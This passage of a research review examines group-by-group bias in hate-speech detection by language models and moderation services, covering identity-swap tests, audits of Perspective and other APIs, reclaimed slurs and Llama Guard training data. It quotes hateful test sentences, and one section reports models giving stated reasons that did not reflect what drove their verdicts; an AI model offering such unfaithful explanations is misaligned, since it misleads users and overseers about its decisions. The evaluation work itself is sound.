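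The intervals are probably too narrow. Wang and Song calculated them by resampling the templates as if they were independent, but some templates are misspelled copies of others, and Hy4 tended to miss both the original and the copy. Nine of its 32 misses about women were spelling variants. Hy4's gap is large enough that a wider interval would still exclude zero, but that may not be true of GLM's gap, which rests on about six sentences.

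Wang and Song present the result as a weakness first seen in BERT that still persists, but it has shrunk considerably. The worse of the two BERT models was more than 30 points less accurate on women than on any other group, while one of the four new models shows no clear gap.

Most of GLM's apparent bias in flagging harmless sentences about Black people came from the choice of test sentences, which swapping the target group controls for. On all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4% for Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (0.2 to 7.8), or three or four sentences out of 96.

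### Measurement non-invariance

Psychologists call a test invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way for everyone who takes it. Wang and Song apply the idea to the groups that texts are about. A classifier is non-invariant if the evidence needed to classify a sentence as hate depends on the group it targets. For example, a sentence might be classified as hate when it is about Muslims but not when it is about women. A researcher who used that classifier to compare abuse across groups would underestimate the abuse of women. High overall accuracy does not prevent this problem, since all four models Wang and Song tested were highly accurate overall. Sending low-confidence answers to a human would not help either, because the models' average confidence in their wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups.

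A vague prompt might explain the gap, since "hateful" can mean many things. Wang and Song therefore added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, and ran the 2,947 sentences again. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for GLM. Neither fall was statistically significant. They correctly conclude that the definition doesn't close the gap, but their data don't rule out an effect. For DeepSeek, the interval for the change runs from −4.1 to +0.5 points, so the definition may have removed most of the gap or none of it.

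The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and this omission had a clearer effect. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. Those new misses also account for nearly half of the apparent improvement for women, who are compared with six groups, including immigrants. Averaged over six groups and 325 templates, the 13 extra misses lower the excess for women by 0.7 points, even if Hy4 catches no more attacks on women than before.

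### What the models gave as their reasons

Wang and Song also compared the reasons a model gave for different versions of the same sentence. For "I have so much disdain for these women", Hy4 described a strong personal dislike that lacked "dehumanizing, violent, or discriminatory content". For the same sentence about trans people, it described disdain for a group with a protected characteristic. When the target was immigrants, it tended to treat hostility as political comment. For example, it classed "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on immigration policy.

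To count such cases, they searched the models' reasons for set phrases that deny the text attacks a group or call it personal, and for others that refer to a protected group or characteristic. Hy4 missed 30 sentences about women that it caught when they targeted some other group. For 22 of these, its reason for the miss denied an attack on a group or called the text personal, while its reason for at least one correct answer mentioned protected status. The count was 9 of 16 for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and 0 of 2 for MiniMax.

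Part of this contrast is expected because a model's reason has to fit its verdict. The obvious reason for labeling a sentence non-hateful is that it doesn't attack a group, while a model that labels it hateful will naturally name the group. Hy4's misses about immigrants show the same contrast in 9 of 15 cases. The verdicts already show whether a model has a double standard, so the reasons are more useful for identifying how it justifies its misses.

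The stated reason also may not have caused the verdict. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that followed that order gave its answer before justifying it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

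Newer models also give misleading reasons, although their reasons are often informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. For 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of observers' errors, but between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and said that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

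Wang and Song accept that a stated reason may not reflect what happens inside the model, and they treat the reasons only as stated criteria. This is enough for a platform that shows the reasons to its moderators or users, who can see the inconsistency whatever caused it. However, a developer can't tell from the reasons alone what to fix.

### When the swap changes the meaning

The comparison is valid only if the sentence means the same thing for every group. Garg and colleagues point out that it often does not. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should not give them the same score. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

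Some HateCheck sentences may change meaning when the target is women. "Woman" is the ordinary English word for an adult female, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" can be a threat against one person for reasons unrelated to her sex, whereas "that Muslim" or "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A model that treats the sentence about the woman as a personal threat may therefore be responding to a real difference in meaning. The human annotators disagreed, since at least four out of five accepted the label for every sentence kept in the dataset. But each annotator labelled about 2,000 sentences, often including several versions of the same template, which may have encouraged them to label those versions the same way. The difference in meaning also doesn't explain every miss, since Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

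Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, describe a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves it hateful, but replacing it with "women" makes it nonsense. To filter out bad swaps, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each new sentence was, and kept only swaps at least as probable as the original. When human judges chose which of two swaps better preserved the sentence, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

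Swapping the target group is especially hard with dehumanizing comparisons because many have a history of use against one group. *Not yet human* (2008) describes experiments in which Americans unconsciously associated Black people with apes, and the association made participants more willing to endorse violence against Black suspects. According to *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa*, racist comparisons of Black people to baboons draw on a settler tradition that classed baboons as vermin. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* suggests that likening a group to different animals may also evoke different traits, such as stupidity for apes and dishonesty for snakes.

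Swapping the target group can change how severe an insult is, but whether this affects the correct answer depends on the question put to the model. Calling any group apes is dehumanizing, so the correct yes-or-no label stays the same even though the insult is worse for some groups than for others. If the model must choose between "subtle" and "blatant", as in Saffari and colleagues' prompts, different answers for different groups could be correct. A sentence such as "... belong in a zoo" may be blatant for a group with a long history of comparison to apes and closer to a crude joke for another. Hints that depend on a stereotype about a particular group can't be swapped at all.

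### Short, artificial sentences

HateCheck's sentences average nine words and contain one idea each, unlike most real posts. Results from templates can also depend on the exact wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reworded five templates for testing toxicity classifiers in 43 ways that kept the meaning, such as changing "is" to "can be described as". With a classifier built on RoBERTa, the rewording raised the measured differences between groups' miss rates by 127% and lowered the differences between their false positive rates by 25%.

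RoBERTa is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that rewording a test of bias about places did not reveal more bias in GPT-6 Luna, although the model's refusal rate on some questions rose from 10% to 61%. HateCheck is also less sensitive to wording than a suite of five templates, because it has about 20 differently worded sentences for most of its hateful tests. Still, it has been public since 2020, and the four models may have been trained on it. That could make them look more accurate and more consistent across groups than they would be on new sentences.

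Test sentences can be made more natural, but this gives researchers less control over them. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) had a language model write new sentences for each group. Its example of explicit dehumanization calls trans people "nothing more than delusional attention seekers", which is closer to real abuse of trans people than "... are scum" but makes little sense for immigrants. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to replace the group in existing posts, producing 15,175 new posts by one method and 21,562 by another. This keeps the style of real posts, but somebody still has to check whether each label is correct after the change.

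### Evidence on dehumanization itself

Wang and Song do not report separate results for the explicit dehumanization test, so the gap they found for women applies to hate speech in general. However, their description of Hy4's errors limits how many explicitly dehumanizing sentences it could have missed. Its 32 misses about women came from 13 of HateCheck's tests, and 24 of them involved strong dislike, profanity, misspellings or very negative descriptions. The other eight came from at least five other tests, so at most four can have been among the 20 sentences that explicitly dehumanize women. Hy4 therefore caught at least 80% of those sentences, and perhaps all of them. Several of its explanations for not labeling a sentence about women as hate also cited a lack of dehumanization, which suggests that it would have labeled open dehumanization as hate.

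Twenty sentences are too few to compare groups closely. If a model missed none of the 20 about women, its true miss rate could be as high as 16%. Most of the sentences also call people things like "scum" or "pests". HateCheck has no test for treating women as objects, and Röttger and colleagues suggest adding abuse specific to particular groups, such as misogynistic tropes. A model could pass the existing test for all seven groups and still miss much of the dehumanizing speech about women.

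The prompt also didn't ask the models about dehumanization, the subject of this report. All four models wrongly flagged the same 26 sentences, when about three would be expected by chance, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups outside the definition. One was "You are human garbage", which counts as an error only because it attacks no protected group. "Yes" would have been a reasonable answer if the prompt had asked about dehumanization. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, at similar rates for all groups, and some of those quotations are dehumanizing.

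A proper test would have the models judge whether each sentence is dehumanizing, with new human labels and several kinds of dehumanizing comparison for each group. It would need fewer sentences than a test on unrelated posts, because each sentence serves as its own control. It would also need a separate analysis of comparisons that have a particular history with one group.

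## Hosted moderation services audited group by group

The identity-swap tests in the previous section used language models that researchers had prompted themselves. Publishers and smaller platforms often rent a hosted moderation service instead, which scores each post for categories such as hate or harassment. The best known, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. Two audits from 2025 compared such services by target group. *Lost in Moderation* tested five services against human labels, and *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared the scores that seven systems gave to identical sentences. Both audits cover hate speech in general, and neither gives separate results for dehumanizing speech.

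### Five services and four datasets

*Lost in Moderation* audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, the auditors sent these services about five million queries in three experiments. They compared the services' decisions with human labels, swapped the names of groups within sentences, and looked for the words that had caused errors. The eight target groups were Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people, and women.

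The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short ones. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. ToxiGen consists of sentences that a language model wrote, many of them hateful only by implication. The auditors say they balanced every dataset so that half of the texts about each group were hateful, but their published accuracies imply a share of about 59% in HateXplain.

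| Service | Civil Comments: miss rate | Civil Comments: false positive rate | ToxiGen: miss rate | ToxiGen: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 52% | 7% |
| Google | 2% | 58% | 36% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 56% | 3% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 75% | 1% |

This report uses corrected ToxiGen figures for OpenAI, with a miss rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 3.32%. The audit gives 33.2% and 5.6%, which don't fit its own accuracy figure of 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a preliminary version of the audit, gives 56.0% and 33.2%. The corrected rates reproduce both the published accuracy and the published F1, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point.

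Every service missed far more of the implied hate in ToxiGen than of the hate in Civil Comments. Amazon's low error rates on Civil Comments may not mean much, because Amazon may have trained its service on that data, according to the preliminary version. Perspective's 75% miss rate is partly due to its cut-off for flagging. Its area under the ROC curve on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but most hateful sentences still scored below the cut-off.

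### Which groups the services got wrong

The auditors describe the error rates for each group mostly in words rather than numbers. The services raised false alarms especially often on texts about Black and LGBTQ people, and they also tended to over-flag texts about Jews and Muslims. Most services often missed attacks on disabled people. They also tended to miss attacks on Asian and Latino people, and Microsoft's service did so the most.

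For a numerical comparison, the auditors calculated a "pinned" area under the curve by mixing the texts about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. A service that scores all texts about gay people too highly does badly on this measure, even if it ranks those texts correctly among themselves, because it scores harmless texts about gay people above hateful texts about others. The table averages the results for Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective.

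| Target group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Disabled people | 0.85 | – | 0.81 |
| Asian people | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Jewish people | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Muslims | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Black people | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Latino people | 0.86 | – | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The ranking of groups depends heavily on the dataset. Texts about LGBTQ people have the lowest score on ToxiGen and tie for the lowest on Civil Comments, but they tie for the highest on HateXplain. Only texts about women score fairly well on all three. In the identity swaps, by contrast, Hy4 missed attacks on women most often, so one system's weaknesses are no guide to another's.

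The table leaves out Google's service because its results may come from how the auditors combined its scores. On ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Google's categories include subjects such as "Religion & Belief", "Health" and "Finance" alongside "Toxic" and "Insult", and the auditors took the highest score among the categories they thought suited each dataset. If they included the subject categories, a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability would have counted as hate speech because of its subject.

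That would explain several odd results. The false positive rate was highest for Jewish and disabled people, reaching 99%. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax". The auditors were also surprised to find no large difference between Google's scores for sentences about Muslims and the same sentences about Christians. One would expect similar scores if both words simply indicate religion. In the preliminary version, the auditors said that they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own, but that the high rate of false positives persisted when they tried other sets of categories.

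### Why replies to hate get flagged while some attacks pass

To find out which words drove the errors, the auditors hid different combinations of words in each misclassified text and measured how the score changed. They used these changes to calculate each word's average contribution, known as its Shapley value. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" raised the hate speech scores of harmless texts, while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful ones.

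Two of the auditors then read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by apparent cause. The table gives the main causes of false alarms as a share of all the causes recorded for each service.

| Apparent cause of the false alarm | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
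| Slur used without hate | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| None: the reader thought the text was hateful | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

These shares don't show how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. If a dataset contains few reclaimed slurs, a service could flag all of them and they would still make up a small share of its false alarms. The two readers also had to guess at causes, and they agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6).

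Still, the pattern suggests that both kinds of error have the same cause. A service that relies heavily on particular words will flag texts that contain them for any reason and give low scores to attacks that avoid them. Someone who objects to an insult against Muslims usually has to mention Muslims and often repeats the insult, and someone who reclaims a slur uses a word that the service has learned to treat as hateful. Among the missed texts, implied hate made up 19% to 28% of the recorded causes, and unfamiliar names for a group made up another 8% to 15%. A service can therefore both flag harmless texts about LGBTQ people and miss attacks on them.

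### The evidence for blaming the training data

The auditors think the services learned these patterns from their training data. If most training texts that contain the word "gay" are hateful, a classifier can lower its training error by treating the word as a sign of hate. If the data contains few attacks on Latino or Asian people, the classifier has fewer examples from which to learn to recognize them.

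In the hate speech dataset HateXplain, people had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences in which the auditors found a neutral name for one of the groups. The share was 97% for sentences naming Muslims and 63% for those naming Asian people. A classifier trained on these sentences using only the group's name would give every sentence naming Muslims a 97% chance of being hateful.

The swapping experiment partly supports this. In about 35,000 sentences, the auditors replaced the name of a group with that of a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Latino" with "white". LGBTQ terms raised the scores from every service, and "gay" alone raised them by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered them. But the shares in HateXplain don't predict this difference, since they were 76% for both LGBTQ and Latino people, although the Latino figure comes from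 only 45 sentences.

HateXplain may not have been part of any service's training data, and the companies don't publish what they used. The lead auditor later took a more cautious position on Perspective. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but can't tell whether they come from the texts, the annotators or the annotators' instructions. Training data is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require retraining a service on different data and testing it again, which only its owner can do.

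### The same slur from an insider and an outsider

The auditors had no information about who wrote the texts, so they couldn't show whose posts the false alarms affected. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They turned 109 tweets containing slurs, all by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, into templates and inserted eight different LGBTQ slurs to create a test set called QueerReclaimLex. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% harmful when assuming the author was an outsider.

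A classifier that sees only the text must give a post the same label whether an insider or an outsider wrote it, so it will inevitably make many mistakes about one set of authors or the other. The language models in the study mostly judged the posts as if outsiders had written them. The false positive rates below are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall as if every author were an insider.

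| Model | All posts, author not stated | Posts clearly written by an insider, author not stated | All posts, author stated and four worked examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 47% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 27% | 11% |

Dorn and colleagues stress that the models did worst on posts whose wording makes clear that an insider wrote them, such as one that refers to the group as "us". No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these posts. But the small share of harmful posts again distorts F1. The published recall figures fit a set in which only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and flagging all 464 would give an F1 of 0.06. All three language models had lower false positive rates on these posts than on the whole set, so they responded somewhat to the wording. GPT-3.5 still flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

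Telling the models that an insider had written the post and giving them four worked examples reduced false alarms considerably, but the models also missed more of the posts that were harmful even when written by an insider. GPT-3.5's recall fell from 97% to 90%, and Mistral's from 65% to 28%. A platform also might not know which groups its users belong to, and a hostile user could pretend to be an insider.

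The absolute rates are probably too high for ordinary posts by queer users. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had already rated as highly toxic, so they started with posts that were difficult for at least one classifier. The models they tested are old, but newer tests show the problem persists. In the posts that Chance and Chang took from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for their November 2026 audit, about 59% of the slurs were reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use.

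Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised the model's F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. It lowered the model's scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so its effect was partly the same as raising the cut-off.

### Identical sentences about 125 groups

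Fasching and Lelkes wrote deliberately hateful sentences, so they did not need human labels. Each sentence begins with "all" or "some", followed by the name of one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase. Most end with one of 70 calls to action, from vague suggestions to appeals for extermination. Combining every option gave 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 for each group. They also made about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences, such as "All [group] are great people".

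The groups include ordinary names such as Christians and immigrants, political labels such as "woke people", and slurs. The hostile phrases include clear dehumanization, such as "are animals", "are diseased" and "are a plague on society", but also complaints such as "are too sensitive". Fasching and Lelkes pooled all these phrases. Only one sentence in 71 has no call to action, so the results mostly describe how systems respond to hostile phrases combined with incitement. The researchers have not released the sentences, so others cannot separate out the dehumanizing ones.

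The seven systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, Perspective, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The general-purpose models rated each text from 1 to 10 and marked whether it needed flagging. In a trial of ten prompts, each model's answers barely changed from one prompt to another (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), so the wording of the prompt can't explain much of the disagreement between the models.

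The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The systems agreed most on severe slurs, which nearly all of them scored highly, and much less on political groups and Christians.

| System | Average score for attacks on "woke people" | Average score for attacks on Christians |
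|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's endpoint distinguished most sharply between religious and political groups, and Mistral's hardly at all. Many hate speech policies protect religion but not political opinion, so the distinction may be deliberate. Averaged over all the systems, attacks based on sexual orientation scored 0.82, race 0.79 and gender 0.77, compared with 0.58 for social class and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

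Fasching and Lelkes also conclude that the systems treat sexual orientation, race and gender more consistently than the other categories, because the scores within those categories vary less. Part of this lower variation is a ceiling effect, since scores that already average 0.82 have little room to vary upwards. The variation within a category also includes differences between mild and extreme sentences, which are unrelated to disagreement between systems.

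### Where each system draws the line

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. For the endpoints, it expresses confidence that a text breaks a rule. For GPT-4o, it corresponds to a severity rating of about 6 out of 10. Fasching and Lelkes therefore also estimated each system's decision boundary, the score at which it switches from not flagging to flagging. For each group, they fitted a logistic regression to the scores and the yes-or-no verdicts:

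probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The boundary is the score at which this probability is one half, or −a / b. They couldn't calculate it for Perspective because Perspective returns no verdicts.

Each endpoint used the same cut-off for every group, 0.40 for OpenAI's and about 0.63 for Mistral's. A shared cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since scores can differ by group. OpenAI's average score for attacks on "woke people" was 0.42, barely above the cut-off, while its average for attacks on Christians was twice the cut-off.

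In the general-purpose models, the boundary varied by group. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asian people. For Claude and GPT-4o, it was close to zero for sentences containing certain slurs, because the models flagged nearly all of those sentences regardless of score. Fasching and Lelkes see these differences as possible signs of bias. However, a general-purpose model gives its rating and verdict in the same short answer and doesn't necessarily derive one from the other. Differences in the boundary show that the relationship between ratings and verdicts is inconsistent across groups, but the verdicts could still be correct.

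### Praise that contains a slur

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Much of the difference came from sentences about unusual groups. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes treat these high scores as false alarms, but Vidgen and colleagues' categories include support for hateful entities, and by that standard Mistral's endpoint was right to score the praise highly.

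Positive sentences with slurs divided the systems even more. Depending on the slur, sentences that praise Black people but call them by a racial slur received average scores of 0.86 to 1.00 from Claude and 0.02 to 0.14 from OpenAI's endpoint. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, but a Black author could use the same sentence to express pride, as the QueerReclaimLex annotations suggest for LGBTQ slurs. Claude's approach would remove many reclaimed uses, while the OpenAI endpoint's approach would leave up many insults that outsiders present as compliments. Since the sentences have no authors, the test can't show which approach makes fewer mistakes.

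### Error and disagreement

*Lost in Moderation* measures error against human labels, so its results depend on the labels being right. When the two auditors reread false alarms from OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective, they disagreed with the dataset's label in roughly a tenth of cases. Fasching and Lelkes measure disagreement between systems, which requires no labels but doesn't show which system is right. A disagreement means that at least one system is wrong only if both apply the same rule, but the services have different rules, and several don't publish a full definition of hate speech.

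Agreement is even harder to interpret, because if all seven systems underestimated attacks on a group by the same amount, the disagreement would be zero. Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining several models to reduce the variation between groups. That would even out differences between individual systems, but it wouldn't correct a weakness they share, such as the difficulty with implied hate that every service showed on ToxiGen.

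The disagreement matters in its own right to a platform choosing a service, because that choice determines which posts stay up. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' scores with people's perceptions of hate speech, which would connect the two kinds of measurement.

### Services that have changed or are closing

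Several of the audited services are shutting down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Content Moderator's successor assigns severity levels instead of a yes or no and works in many languages, while the old classifiers worked only in English.

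OpenAI's endpoint still exists, but the two audits tested different models behind it. Fasching and Lelkes used "omni-moderation-latest", a name OpenAI can attach to a new model at any time. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes an earlier study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service and found that 49% fewer were rated toxic. The general-purpose models in the second audit are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is already out of service.

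No repeat of either audit seems to have been published in 2026. Chance and Chang come closest, but they cover only three slurs, and 141 of their 300 posts come from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, which annotators wrote to fool a classifier. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested Perspective and several open models on tweets, but compared languages instead of target groups. In every language, fully automatic moderation would have either removed a lot of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

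Researchers will soon be unable to test Perspective on new sentences. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still calculate its error rates by group where those datasets record the target group. The scores are published with record numbers instead of the texts, so users must obtain the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

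## Llama Guard's gaps and attempts to close them by training

Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, is an open classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model. It sorts texts into categories of unsafe content, including hate. Anyone can download it, test it group by group and train it further, whereas outsiders can't retrain a hosted service. Researchers have found that it detects attacks on some groups much better than others, and have tried to narrow such gaps in other models with extra training data, reweighting and better prompts. These studies cover hate speech or social bias in general and don't score dehumanizing speech separately.

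### Machine-written test texts

The most detailed group scores for Llama Guard 3 come from *PersonaHate*, which used the test set from *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Shen and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to say something positive, neutral or harmful about each of 34 groups. Discarding refusals left 7,838 texts. Two of the researchers labelled each text and a third settled disagreements. They classed 3,641 texts as hateful. The labellers' agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85) was far higher than crowd workers have reached on dehumanization, probably because praise and abuse written on request are easy to tell apart.

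Each group has 208 to 253 texts, but the share that is hateful ranges from 34% for bisexual people to 62% for men. F1 rises with that share, so the last column of the next table shows what each F1 would be if half of each group's texts were hateful. The error rates are calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of hateful texts.

| Category | Hateful share | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate | F1 | F1 at equal shares |
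|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 54% | 94.7% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Origin | 51% | 93.4% | 17.3% | 6.0% | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| Disability | 43% | 89.4% | 18.8% | 7.2% | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Gender | 46% | 92.4% | 22.7% | 5.4% | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| Race | 43% | 87.7% | 20.5% | 8.5% | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Sexuality | 38% | 84.4% | 27.0% | 8.3% | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| All texts | 46% | 91.1% | 19.4% | 6.8% | 85.5 | 86.0 |

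With equal shares, the gap between religion and sexuality shrinks from 11.3 to 8.7 points, so the make-up of the test set accounts for about a quarter of it. Most of the rest comes from missed attacks. If Llama Guard caught the same proportion of attacks based on sexuality as on religion, the adjusted score for sexuality would rise from 80.5 to 88.0. Lowering the false positive rate for sexuality to the rate for religion would add only about one point. Gender and race have the same adjusted score, but Llama Guard misses more attacks based on gender and raises more false alarms about race.

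### Straight people and men

Among the 34 subgroups, F1 ranges from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people. It is also low for men (73.8), followed by Native Americans (79.1) and Asian people (80.2). *PersonaHate* doesn't give precision and recall for subgroups, but the category totals limit their possible values. In the sexuality category, Llama Guard missed about 94 hateful texts and raised about 47 false alarms. Its F1 of 63.5 for straight people therefore means it missed between 33 and 55 of the 103 hateful texts about them, or 32% to 53%.

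By the same arithmetic, the combined F1 for gay, lesbian and bisexual people is between 83 and 86, close to the overall score, so the category's low score comes mainly from attacks on straight people. For men, the miss rate is between 26% and 41%, while the combined F1 for the other gender groups is 87 or 88. A classifier that flagged every text about men would have an F1 of 76, slightly higher than Llama Guard's.

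The texts about straight people aren't hard for every classifier. On the same test set, Shen and colleagues found that Perspective did better on straight people (a macro-F1 of 0.83) than on gay people (0.67). On human-written posts, it did better on gay people (0.80) than on straight people (0.76). Llama Guard may have learned from data that left out attacks on dominant groups, as Vidgen and colleagues' dataset does, but its high score for Christians doesn't fit that explanation well. A developer who tries only to close the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups would start with straight people and men, whether or not the platform's policy protects them.

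### How PersonaHate makes training data

*PersonaHate* started with descriptions of imaginary speakers, so that its training texts would cover many groups and many ways of expressing hate. GPT-4o inferred about 306,000 of these descriptions from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers added 200,000 descriptions of ordinary people from an existing collection, then picked 2,285 that differed from one another as much as possible.

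Eight language models next wrote short monologues in the voice of each speaker, one favorable and one unfavorable, about each of the 34 groups. Removing refusals left 791,283 texts. The researchers labelled a text hateful if at least four of six AI systems classified it that way. They then built a training set of 67,452 texts by taking up to 1,000 hateful texts about each group and an equal number of non-hateful ones. Only straight people and atheists had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts written about them.

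Balancing the numbers doesn't ensure that the labels are equally strict for every group. The judges labelled 19.8% of the texts about women hateful but only 4.5% of those about men, although each model received the same number of requests about both. The models may have written milder texts about men, or the judges may have been less likely to label equally harsh texts hateful when they were about men. Llama Guard 3 was itself one of the six judges, so some of its weaknesses could have passed into the training data. The majority vote of three human annotators matched the labels on 87% of 400 texts, but the researchers didn't report agreement by group.

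### Twelve groups before and after training

Group scores before and after training exist only for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. The researchers chose 12 groups where they considered the model weak. For each group, they trained one version on roughly 2,000 texts about that group alone and compared it with a version trained on all 67,452 texts. The table gives F1 on the HateBench texts. The first column of scores is for a hypothetical classifier that flags every text.

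| Group | Flag everything | Untrained | Trained on that group | Trained on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 68.7 | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Muslims | 69.3 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Christians | 75.9 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 76.2 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Migrant workers | 67.6 | 33.2 | 69.2 | 84.3 |
| White people | 68.5 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
| Black people | 58.3 | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
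| Women | 63.8 | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
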